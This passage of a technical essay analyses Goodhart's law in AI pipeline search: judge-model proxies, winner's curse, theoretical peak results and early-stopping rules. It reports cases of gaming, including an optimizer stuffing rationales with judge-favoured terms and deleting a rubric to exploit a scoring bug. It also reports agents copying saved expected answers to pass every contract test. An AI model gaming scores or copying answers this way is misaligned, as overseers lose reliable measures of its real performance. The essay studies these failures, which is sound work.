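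The search here chose benchmark tasks and did not tune an AI pipeline, but the arithmetic of selection is the same, so a pipeline search with a small validation set has the same problem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example from tuning the prompt of a judge model that rates code. The judge exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on all 54. Since the 54 include those 15, the rate on the other 39 must have been about 41%.

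Part of that drop may have come from a difference in who rated the directories. Senior engineers rated the 15, but a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. The judge may have learned the engineers' taste and then failed to match the model's imitation of it. This comparison includes measurements only at the end points.

### Wrong metrics in production

Wahi's report covers several months of automated prompt optimization on ten test suites, nine of them in legal and commercial document review. The approval rate that rose from 23.1% to 80.0% comes from this report. The judge gave extra weight to certain key terms, so the optimizer added an instruction to begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of them. Wahi gives only the first and last approval rates, and no figures for precision at finding defects, which did not change.

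In another case, true quality fell. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels had a bug, and it labeled an agreement compliant even though mandatory tax clauses were missing. The pipeline correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the scoring counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which plainly made the compliance checker worse. Wahi doesn't say how much the score or real performance changed.

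Faulty scoring code can also make a bad pipeline score well. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge model's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote loose prose without ratings, and the scoring program recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because human ratings tended to lie near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the placeholder as the best prompt. A person noticed the problem during a review.

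Wahi also ran agents with access to the files on their machine. The agents found saved results from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers, and passed all 47 contract cases. Without tools or those files, the same pipeline passed 68.1%. A search that selected on the perfect score would have had no room to improve and no way to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

These cases come from one operator's systems and appear in the report because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. As a rough indication, Wahi reports that the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes over about fifty iterations. Six were plain drops in the pass rate, which any search that compares scores would catch. Three were instructions to read files or run commands, and only a few of the rest involved a score that could not be trusted.

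### Gains that held on new tasks

Other searches found improvements that carried over. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GEPA's optimizer on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which an agent finds and moves objects. The environment itself checks whether the agent has reached the goal. The researchers divided the agent's instructions into four parts: role, strategy, format rules, and control rules (such as when to retry or stop).

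Optimizing only the control rules raised the number of held-out tasks solved from 86 to 102 out of 134 (64.2% to 76.1%). The new rules told the agent to skip actions that had already failed, open closed containers before taking things out, and stop once it had reached the goal. Optimizing any of the other three parts alone made no significant difference. The reported p-value for the control rules is 0.0046. Multiplying it by four, a cautious correction for picking the best of four attempts, gives about 0.018, which still suggests a real gain.

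The study reports only start and end points, but two of its results give some sense of the noise in the scores. One run divided 64 rollouts among the four parts and accepted no changes, so its final instructions were identical to the original. Running them again still gave a score of 65.7%, two tasks more than the first time. Another run used all 64 rollouts on the control rules, twice as many as the successful run, but reached only 72.4%. The two runs were separate searches, and a difference of five tasks in 134 could easily be chance, so these results don't show that quality peaked and then declined.

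On a second benchmark, WebShop, in which an agent buys products that match a description, the search accepted no changes, even when all of the budget went to the control rules. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because WebShop's reward is easier to game and the optimizer did not game it. That seems too generous, because a short search that accepts no changes can't acquire an exploit, and its result is weak evidence of what a longer search would do.

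Wahi's largest suite gives a second positive case. It has 100 contract-editing tasks, with 81 used for optimization and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the optimization tasks (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the held-out tasks (two more). Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalization. Wahi also says that rerunning an unchanged suite typically changes the result by at most one task, so the held-out gain is only just outside the usual variation. Because the same kind of judge model graded both sets, the result is some evidence against overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't show whether the judge was right.

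### What separates the good results from the bad

The ALFWorld search was protected because its program checked what the designers wanted, which was whether the object had ended up in the right place. A judge model is risky because it usually can't check what the designers want, but a deterministic program can have the same defect. Hinted MMLU scored answers by exact match against a stored letter, and that letter was wrong on half of the questions. The tax rules were lost in a similar way, through a false label. The distinction between exact checks and judge models therefore fits ALFWorld and the inflated approval rate, but it doesn't explain Hinted MMLU.

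An exact check must also be inaccessible to the pipeline. The contract agents that copied the saved answers would have passed any check against those answers, however accurate the answers were.

The breadth of the tasks affects both noise and how much an exploit can add to the average score. A set of 15 directories is easier to overfit than a set of 81 contracts. If an exploit works on a share s of the tasks and adds g to the score on each of them, it raises the average by s × g. In Hinted MMLU, s was one half, so following the hints could add almost 0.5, far more than any real improvement. If only 2% of the questions had contained hints, the exploit would have gained about one task in a validation set of 50, and candidates that were merely lucky would often have beaten it. Similarly, a single false label is worth six points in a suite of 17 tasks but only one point in a suite of 100.

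Breadth does not protect against an exploit that works everywhere, such as the preamble of approved vocabulary, which could go in front of every rationale. The refund promise in the retailer's pipeline falls between these cases. It helps with unhappy customers, so its effect on the score depends on how many validation messages come from them.

How much the search is allowed to change also affects real quality, for better or worse. The optimizer that deleted a rubric could do so because it was free to rewrite the whole prompt. Wahi later capped the number of edits and examples per round, blocked instructions to read files or run commands, and required that the output format stay the same. Such limits would prevent the deletion of a rubric but not the addition of a preamble, which is an ordinary edit of normal size. They can also block real gains. In ALFWorld, almost all of the improvement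 came from one of the four parts of the instructions, so a search restricted to the other three would have found almost no improvement.

That freedom includes what the rewriting model can and will propose. Biddulph and Carroll varied this condition by adding an instruction to look for exploits while keeping the task and the reward the same. None of these studies varied any other condition this way. The other comparisons are between different tasks, models and budgets, so the explanation for them is plausible but untested.

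### Jumps instead of a gradual decline

Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small steps, so the reward-model curves bend before they fall. But a prompt edit affects every task at once. Wahi points out in the framework paper *Optimizing the Score* that one line can change a model's behavior substantially while a long addition may do very little, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

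Biddulph and Carroll also trained the model with reinforcement learning on the same task, which allows a rough comparison. They kept a checkpoint each time the proxy reward had risen by 0.05, which gave 10 or 11 intermediate checkpoints per training run in Word Chain. Their analysis of GEPA's prompts for that task covers 99 prompts from what appear to be 36 searches, or fewer than three per search. A plot of true quality for one of those searches would have only two or three points, hardly enough to show a bend.

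In Hinted MMLU, the exploit also appeared very early. Of the 632 prompts analyzed, 603 mentioned it. Stopping early would have helped little, because there was almost nothing to go back to except the original prompt.

Steps this large also occur in real systems. In one of Wahi's suites, a single change cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This change was harmless because the score fell and the system undid it. The preamble moved the score by about as much but raised it, and a search keeps changes that raise the score.

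An exploit can also be present for some time before it has much effect. One kind of hint in Hinted MMLU was an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier, and the optimized prompts instructed the model to repeat it. But the user's message instructed the model not to anchor on its previous response, and the model often followed that instruction instead. When Biddulph and Carroll removed that line, the proxy reward of one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. In a pipeline with several modules, an edit to one prompt could presumably activate an exploit already in another, and an operator who looked only at the latest edit might not find the cause.

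Jumps in single searches can still produce a smooth curve on average. Suppose that without any exploit, the retailer's search would gradually raise the share of problems solved from 60% toward 70%. Each new candidate has a 1% chance of introducing the refund promise, which costs 20 points of true quality and wins every later comparison. If g(t) is the true quality without the exploit after t candidates, the average over many searches is

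g(t) − 0.20 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ).

With g(t) = 0.60 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ), the figures are:

| Candidates tried | Searches with the exploit | True quality without it | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| 23 | 21% | 0.669 | 0.628 |
| 60 | 45% | 0.695 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.699 | 0.573 |

Average real quality across searches rises, peaks at about 23 candidates and then declines gently, much like the curve for a reward model. Each individual search, however, improves slowly until it reaches the exploit at some random point and loses 20 points at once. At 23 candidates, about four-fifths of the searches are still free of the exploit and would gain from continuing for a while. For the other fifth, stopping is already too late to prevent the loss.

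If the retailer had true scores from a hundred earlier searches, stopping at 23 would be a sensible policy. True scores from the early part of the current search would help much less. Gao and colleagues could predict the decline by fitting a formula to the first part of a best-of-n curve, because the decline followed from a trend already present there. In this example, the true scores just before the jump look exactly like those of a search that will never find the exploit. The best candidate is the last one before the jump, but the retailer can identify it only after the jump, by measuring true quality on both sides.

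True quality could also decline gradually, because some judge models have biases that a search can exploit a little at a time. Wahi found that a judge scored tidy, well-named code 4 out of 5 for robustness despite a serious memory leak, while the human expert scored it 1. A search against such a judge might make the code look slightly tidier with each edit while neglecting how it runs. None of these studies followed a pipeline search closely enough to observe such a decline.

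Real improvements can also come as jumps, so a sudden gain after a long flat stretch doesn't by itself mean that the search has found an exploit. In six rounds of tuning the judge model for code, the judge matched the reference ratings on 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and then 28 of 54 directories. The first five prompts differed in their rubrics and checking steps, and none of those changes helped. The sixth only required the judge to write its reasons before its score. These results are the closest thing to a full curve in Wahi's report, although they measure agreement with reference ratings that mostly came from a model.

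## When a peak exists and whether the proxy score reveals it

The gap between a proxy score and true quality can keep growing even if true quality never falls. Whether true quality peaks during a search depends on the kind of error in the proxy score, and the pipeline studies measured true quality too rarely to show which kind was present. Theory can help because different kinds of error produce different curves.

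*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. In regressional Goodhart, a search that selects high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches candidates so unusual that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, raising the score breaks its link with quality. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the score. The types often occur together but have very different implications for stopping.

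### Noise alone gives no peak

Suppose the retailer's rewriting model proposes pipelines independently. They solve 60% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge model has no bias, but it marks only 100 messages per pipeline, so each mark has a random error whose standard deviation is also about 5 points. Gao and colleagues derive the true quality to expect from a candidate with proxy score p:

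expected true quality = q + (p − q − z) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here q is the average true quality of the proposals and z is the average error, which is zero in this case. The formula is exact if quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

The two variances are equal here, so half of any lead in the mark is real. A pipeline with a mark of 74% should solve about 67% of problems. For the top-scoring pipeline in searches of different sizes, the averages are:

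| Candidates tried | Judge model's mark | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 68.9% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 71.5% |

A widening proxy gap is not evidence that true quality has peaked. In the retailer's search, the gap grows from about 5 points at ten candidates to 11 at a thousand, but true quality never falls. Stopping at 10 candidates instead of 100 would shrink the gap but lower true quality by more than three points.

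*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means applying the formula above. That corrects the retailer's expectations, but if every candidate has the same number of validation tasks, it doesn't change which pipeline comes first, because every score shrinks toward the average by the same proportion.

The starting pipeline can be an exception, because it isn't a random proposal. Suppose it already solves 70% of problems. About half the time, a search of ten candidates will replace it with one that scores higher by luck but is usually worse, and average true quality falls to about 68%. Average true quality rises back above 70% only after a few hundred candidates. This may explain some of the searches in the coin-flip study that ended below their starting point. Here the retailer should either run a very long search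 or not search at all, and stopping after ten candidates is close to the worst choice.

### Errors that selection or editing creates

The gold scores did fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so noise of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with the constant β in their formulas, and part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. In their model, retraining the proxy on fresh labels helps with β but not with α.

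Extremal errors can arise in two ways. The proxy may be a simplification that works only in the ordinary range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because they were better in its training data, and continues to do so past the point where length helps. Alternatively, the relationship between the proxy and true quality may change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. In both cases, true quality can improve up to the boundary and decline beyond it, so early stopping makes most sense for this type of error. *Embedded Agency* warns that the change may be sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

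Causal errors depend on how the search raises the score. The preamble of approved vocabulary from Wahi's report is probably an example. Careful rationales tend to contain the right terms, so selecting naturally written rationales that contain them might well find careful ones. But adding the terms to every rationale raises the approval rate without making any rationale more careful. A search such as GEPA is especially prone to this error because its rewriting model reads the grader's comments and edits the prompt directly. If the edit does no harm, true quality levels off, and stopping early only saves money.

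Early stopping is least suited to adversarial errors, because a capable agent might game the score on its first attempt, when the search has applied almost no pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The agents that copied saved answers to contract cases similarly found another way to produce what earned the reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might break down with stronger ones.

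### Rare but very large errors

The regressional result relied on normally distributed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the error independent of true quality but changes how often very large errors occur. In its model, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the search accepts any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means more optimization pressure.

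With exponentially distributed errors, true quality levels off as the threshold rises. Each time the error a candidate needs to pass rises by a given amount, its probability of passing falls by the same factor. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it reduces good and bad candidates' chances in the same proportion, so the mix of accepted candidates stays the same. The plateau is at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at 0.66 if it averages 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless but harmless.

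Under a power law, very large errors are much more common, and the true quality of accepted candidates rises and then falls as the threshold increases. To pass a threshold of 2, a worthless candidate needs an error of 2 and a perfect one needs an error of 1. To pass a threshold of 100, they need errors of 100 and 99, which are almost equally likely under a power law, so quality hardly affects which candidates pass. As the threshold keeps rising, the accepted candidates end up no better than random ones. This is the strong form, in which further optimization does harm.

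How soon the harm arrives depends on the size of the errors. Suppose every error is at least 0.01 and the chance that one exceeds x is (0.01/x)^2.5, so that only about one error in 300 is above 0.1. The results are:

| Threshold | Candidates accepted | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 60 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.55 |

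A search of a hundred pipelines would never get far enough to suffer from these errors, though it might with larger ones. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest accepting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. For a correlation of 0.99, that is 14%. The guide gives the order of magnitude at best. In the example above, where the correlation is nearly 0.999, it gives 5%, but true quality keeps improving until the search accepts only about 1.4%.

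Heavy tails also weaken the protection from a KL limit. The earlier ceiling of σ√(2·KL) on any change in the average score assumed tails no heavier than a bell curve's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to one in a thousand increases its average score by at least a point, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.013 nats. If the chance fell exponentially instead, as e^−t, the same shift would require a divergence of about 1 nat. In both cases 999 responses in a thousand are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues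 show only that such policies exist, and training may well find others.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Scores from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 generated responses. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of text, but using the best of these in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

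A judge model's mark can't exceed 1, so errors of 100 can't occur in the retailer's search. They could occur if the retailer scored pipelines by a measure with no upper limit, such as revenue per conversation. But a capped score can still produce a peak, because an error doesn't need to be enormous to rank a bad pipeline above a good one.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues found a peak, even though the open reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the peak most likely occurred because the errors depend on true quality, but they can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' proxies had heavier tails than the open models.

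They give an example in which such dependence limits what optimization can achieve. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true quality outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality, and no error has a heavy tail.

Candidates that score above 1 have an average true quality of about 0.74, but for those above 4 the average is only 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling candidates with a lucky error. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches zero as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling candidates need slightly less luck to pass, but their main point is still correct. Average true quality approaches a ceiling as the threshold rises, whereas with independent errors of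 this kind it would keep rising.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for a high threshold m the average quality of the accepted candidates is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the retailer's search. Quality is proportional to m, so under joint normality it can't rise first and fall later, no matter how strongly the error depends on quality. When quality varies more than the error does, which is the case they prove, the fraction is always positive. When the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point, and the best policy is not to optimize at all.

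Majka and El-Mhamdi call the rising case benign, even though the correlation between score and quality among the accepted candidates falls to zero. So if the retailer finds that scores no longer predict which of its ten highest-scoring pipelines is best, it can't conclude that the search has passed its peak.

In their other case, large errors go mainly to bad candidates, and optimization drives quality down to its lowest possible value, faster when the tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse example, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet optimization makes quality infinitely bad because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. The refund promise is a mild case of this pattern, since the pipelines that the judge model overrates most are also among the worst. For an operator, which candidates get the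 large errors probably matters more than how large the errors can be.

### How many times the curve can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general theorem about the shape of the curve. It describes each candidate by its proxy percentile u, the share of proposals that score no higher. The theorem requires higher percentiles to become more likely relative to lower ones, across the whole range, as the search gets stronger. Best-of-n meets this condition because, for example, going from 10 candidates to 20 multiplies the probability density at u by 2u¹⁰, which is larger for higher u. The theorem also requires the rate at which the log density changes with n, which is 1/n + log u for best-of-n, to increase with u.

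Under these conditions, and with a bounded true reward, Khalaf and colleagues conclude that average true reward must either rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on whether true quality is rising or falling with u at the two ends of the percentile range. For example, if true quality is rising at the bottom end and falling at the top end, average true reward has a peak.

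The theorem claims too much, however. Suppose true quality at percentile u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its average is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

This rises to 0.55 at four candidates, falls to 0.45 at 26, and then climbs toward 1. True quality rises with u at both ends of the range, so under the published classification the gain should be steady. The error is in the proof, which applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise with log-normally distributed errors, but only numerically, and they warned that the computation might be inaccurate.

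For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That seems plausible if a search has only one kind of exploit and it always scores highest. It is less plausible if the proposals include several kinds of unusual pipeline. Suppose pipelines that promise refunds score higher than ordinary ones, and a few pipelines that look up the order score higher still. A longer search would first find good ordinary pipelines, then ones that promise refunds, and finally ones that look up orders. If the retailer stopped at the first decline in true quality, it would miss the best pipelines.

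Independent proposals meet the theorem's conditions on the search, but GEPA and Meta-Harness don't obviously meet them, because their proposers learn from earlier scores. A later candidate may score higher than anything the original proposer could have written. Its percentile among the original proposals is then 1, whether it is an exploit or a real improvement. The theorem doesn't rule out the true score changing direction many times during such a search. It also describes averages over many searches, while a single search can jump from good to bad in one edit. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune looks for the turning point in a sample with both proxy and true scores, and it assumes there is only one.

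### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain. Their agent knows its environment but has only a proxy for the true reward. It chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximizes

λ × (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies).

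λ is the optimization pressure. The starting policies are the best that anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount, optimized at some λ, gives higher average true reward than the starting policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They assume finitely many policies and outcomes, and that starting policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in true reward.

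A little pressure can help because, when λ is small, the change in true reward is about λ times the average covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. So if policies that score higher also tend to be better, the first small push improves true reward. For the retailer, the start of a search is probably worthwhile if the judge model ranks the initial proposals even slightly better than chance.

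A further theorem concerns unlimited pressure, where the agent fully optimizes the proxy. For the agent's average true reward to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. This minimum is inversely proportional to the highest probability with which the agent could attain any particular outcome. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding benchmark for an agent pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

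If both theorems apply and all policies look equally good in advance, average true reward must peak somewhere between no pressure and unlimited pressure. But the requirement for millions of bits assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. (An extension allows for groups of outcomes with identical rewards.) The requirement also concerns agents that can bring about an immense range of outcomes, which a customer-support pipeline can't. Goldilocks' Law establishes only that some suitable proxy exists, and the retailer's judge model may not be one. It also doesn't help to find the right λ. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as one way of limiting pressure, but their theorems don't indicate whether to stop after 10 candidates or 10,000.

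### Why the proxy score cannot locate the peak

Anyone who knows one number, ε, can calculate the peak in a small example. Suppose again that the retailer's pipelines are independent proposals and that u is a pipeline's proxy percentile. True quality equals u, except that the top share ε of pipelines are worthless exploits. The judge model ranks nearly all pipelines perfectly and is wrong only about those it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues built a similar flaw into an experiment with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made true reward fall as the proxy rose within the top share of responses, and average true reward rose and then fell, as expected.

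If the retailer tries n pipelines and keeps the one with the highest mark, the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Only winners below 1 − ε are worth anything, so average true quality is the integral of u × n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 − ε:

average true quality = n/(n + 1) × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

The first factor reflects the benefit of choosing from more pipelines, and the second reflects the growing risk of including an exploit. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(n + 1) = −1/log(1 − ε), which is close to 1/ε for small ε. The peak is therefore near n = 1/√ε.

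| Pipelines tried | Average proxy percentile | True quality if ε = 0 | True quality if ε = 1% | True quality if ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

With 5% exploits the peak is at 4 pipelines, with 1% it is at about 10, and without exploits there is no peak. Both numbers are small for a search. They depend only weakly on the assumption that exploits are worthless. If each exploit had a true quality of 0.5 instead of zero, the peak for ε = 5% would move from 4 pipelines to 7.

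The average proxy percentile is n/(n + 1) for every value of ε, and the full sequence of percentiles has the same probability distribution whether or not any of the pipelines are exploits. The raw scores can be the same too, since ε changes only the quality they correspond to. The proxy scores therefore contain no information about ε, so any stopping rule that uses only those scores must stop at the same points, with the same probabilities, whatever ε is. If the rule usually stops after 4 pipelines, the retailer gives up almost a fifth of the attainable quality when there are no exploits. If it usually continues to 100 and 5% of the pipelines are exploits, the retailer almost always deploys a worthless one.

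An exploit sometimes causes a sudden jump in the score, but a real improvement can too, as in the tuning of the judge model for code. A rule that stops at jumps may still work well for a particular pipeline, but the retailer would need true scores from earlier searches, or some other outside evidence, to know that it does.

The retailer could choose a stopping point from an assumption alone. If it thought it equally likely that there were no exploits and that 5% of the pipelines were exploits, average true quality would peak at about 0.73 after six pipelines. If it were sure there were no exploits, it would continue until its budget ran out. The marks would look the same in both cases, so the choice between stopping at six and continuing depends entirely on what the retailer believes about its judge model. To replace that belief with evidence, it would need information other than marks, such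 as true scores for a few pipelines or a justified limit on how wrong the judge model can be. In reinforcement learning, a stopping point can be derived from such a limit with a geometric argument.

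## Stopping when gains fall within the noise

Most searches use a stopping rule based only on their own scores. Such rules can't locate a peak in real quality caused by exploits, but they can end the search once any further gain would be too small to distinguish from chance. This saves money and can prevent some of the harm from sampling noise.

### Patience rules

The idea comes from ordinary model training. Training a neural network takes many passes over the training data, and the network's performance on other data often improves at first and then gets worse. Developers measure the error on a validation set after each pass. They stop once the error has not improved for a fixed number of passes, called the patience, and keep the version with the lowest error. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history, including Prechelt's comparison of 14 stopping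 criteria. Prechelt already distinguished the pass at which training ends from the version the developer keeps.

Model training uses the validation set only to choose among versions produced from the training data. Pipeline search also uses validation scores to decide which candidates to build on, so a lucky score can influence everything that comes later.

WirelessAgent++ is a program that designs AI workflows for wireless-network tasks. In each round a language model edits an earlier workflow, and the program scores the result five times on the validation problems and takes the median. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessAgent++*, track the average of the three best scores so far. If Δ is the change in that average from one round to the next and σ is the standard error of the change, the search stops when

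|Δ| ≤ z × σ for five rounds in a row.

By default z is zero, which switches the noise term off, so the search stops after five rounds in which the top-three average does not change. A higher z can stop a search that is still improving, because the rule compares each round only with the one before. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point and z is 2. The threshold is then 1.6 points, so a search that raised its top-three average by 1.5 points in each of five rounds would stop, despite gaining 7.5 points in total.

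On a benchmark of homework problems, the starting workflow scored 62.44%. The second round added a step that checks the arithmetic by running code, which raised the score to 80.86%. The best workflow, at 81.78%, came in round 14, and the search ended after 19 rounds. Elsewhere in the same program, Tong and colleagues treat any change of up to 2 points as neutral. By that standard, the last 17 rounds brought no improvement over the second, though the whole search cost only $4.95.

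Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Is the New Mutation*, use a different test. In each round of their search, a language model combines five earlier workflows into a new one, which they score three times on the validation set. After at least 20 rounds, the search stops if none of the last four scores beats the one just before them by more than 0.01%. The test doesn't use the best score so far, so one lucky score can end the search. If scores are only fluctuating and no longer improving, the first of any five is the highest one time in five, so each check has a 20% chance of ending the search.

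Four of their six searches stopped after 25 to 28 rounds, and the other two reached the limit of 30. Three of the four had found their best new workflow by round 15 and then ran for at least 12 more rounds without beating it. One of the two that reached the limit found its best workflow in round 29. It is hard to see what patience would have suited all six. Similarly, when Wahi tuned a judge model for code on a smaller scale, a patience of four rounds would have ended the tuning just before the one prompt that helped.

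The right patience depends on how often real improvements arrive. If each round has a 10% chance of producing one, the chance of seeing none is 59% over five rounds and 4% over thirty. Operators rarely know this rate in advance, and it usually falls during the search. Hines and Hines (2026) object in *ScoreStop* that patience has no interpretable scale, because the same value has different effects across datasets, sample sizes and metrics.

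### The winner's curse

Noise affects the winner's score as well as the decision to stop. The best of many equally good candidates scores above its true quality, an effect called the winner's curse. If the retailer compares 100 pipelines that all solve 70% of problems, with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points (about 525 validation messages), the winner scores about 75% on average, 5 points too high. The inflation is about 3 points with ten candidates and 6.5 with a thousand. Halving the inflation takes four times as many messages. The same effect probably influenced CUA-Speedrun's search over benchmark tasks, whose gains did not carry over to a held-out model.

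Later candidates then have to beat the inflated score. A pipeline that really solves 73% of problems will score above 75% only 16% of the time. Even if the search found five such pipelines in a row, there is a 42% chance that none of them would beat the leader's score. A search with a patience of five would then stop and keep a pipeline worse than any of the five.

The retailer can remove the inflation by scoring the leader again on fresh messages. Rerunning it on the same messages helps much less. The repeated runs in WirelessAgent++ and in the fusion search average out the variation between runs, but not the luck of which tasks were in the validation set.

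Comparing two pipelines task by task is more precise than comparing their averages. Hines and Hines do something similar for boosted decision trees, a kind of model that training builds up by adding one small tree at a time. Before each addition, they test whether the validation data show any real slope in the direction of the next tree. If g is the slope on one validation example, their statistic for n examples is

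T = n × (average of g)² / (average of g²).

Training stops when T is too small to rule out chance, so the threshold has the same meaning for every dataset. In the reported experiments, the method was competitive with ordinary patience rules.

A pipeline has no slope, but the formula also works with the difference between two pipelines' marks on each task. For pass-or-fail marks it reduces to

T = (b − c)² / (b + c),

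where b is the number of tasks that only the new pipeline passes and c the number that only the old one passes. This is a standard test named after the statistician Quinn McNemar. Chance alone pushes T above 3.84 about 5% of the time. An edit that fixes nine of the retailer's messages and breaks four gives T = 1.9, so the gain of five messages could easily be luck. The threshold has to be stricter in a long search, because 100 useless edits would still produce two or three apparent improvements at this level.

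### A bound on the improvement that remains

A patience rule is based on recent rounds, but the operator wants to know how much the search could still gain. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to estimate this directly for Bayesian optimization, which searches for good hyperparameters. These are settings that a developer fixes before training a model, such as the learning rate. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the error of every possible setting with a margin of uncertainty, and chooses what to try next based on those predictions.

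Let ε be the largest difference, over all settings, between the error measured on validation data and the true error on new data. Let r be the amount by which the best setting found so far exceeds the lowest measured error that any setting could reach. Makarova and colleagues show that

true error of the chosen setting − true error of the best setting ≤ 2ε + r.

In the proof, the chosen setting's true error is at most ε above its measured error, which is r above the lowest measured error. The lowest measured error is no higher than the measured error of the truly best setting, which is at most ε above that setting's true error. The chosen setting's true error is therefore at most r + 2ε above the best setting's. If ε is 2 points, reducing r from 10 to 2 lowers this bound from 14 points to 6. Reducing r from 2 to zero lowers it only to 4, so the paper suggests stopping when r is about as large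 as ε.

Neither number is known, so the rule estimates both. To estimate r, it finds the highest plausible error for each setting tried so far and takes the lowest of these. It then subtracts the lowest plausible error of any setting, tried or untried. The difference is the largest improvement still plausible under the statistical model.

For ε, the rule uses cross-validation, in which the developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If s² is the variance of the ten results, the variance of their average is about

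(1/10 + 1/9) × s² = 0.21 s².

The second fraction accounts for the overlap between the ten training sets. If the results have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the search stops once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than that.

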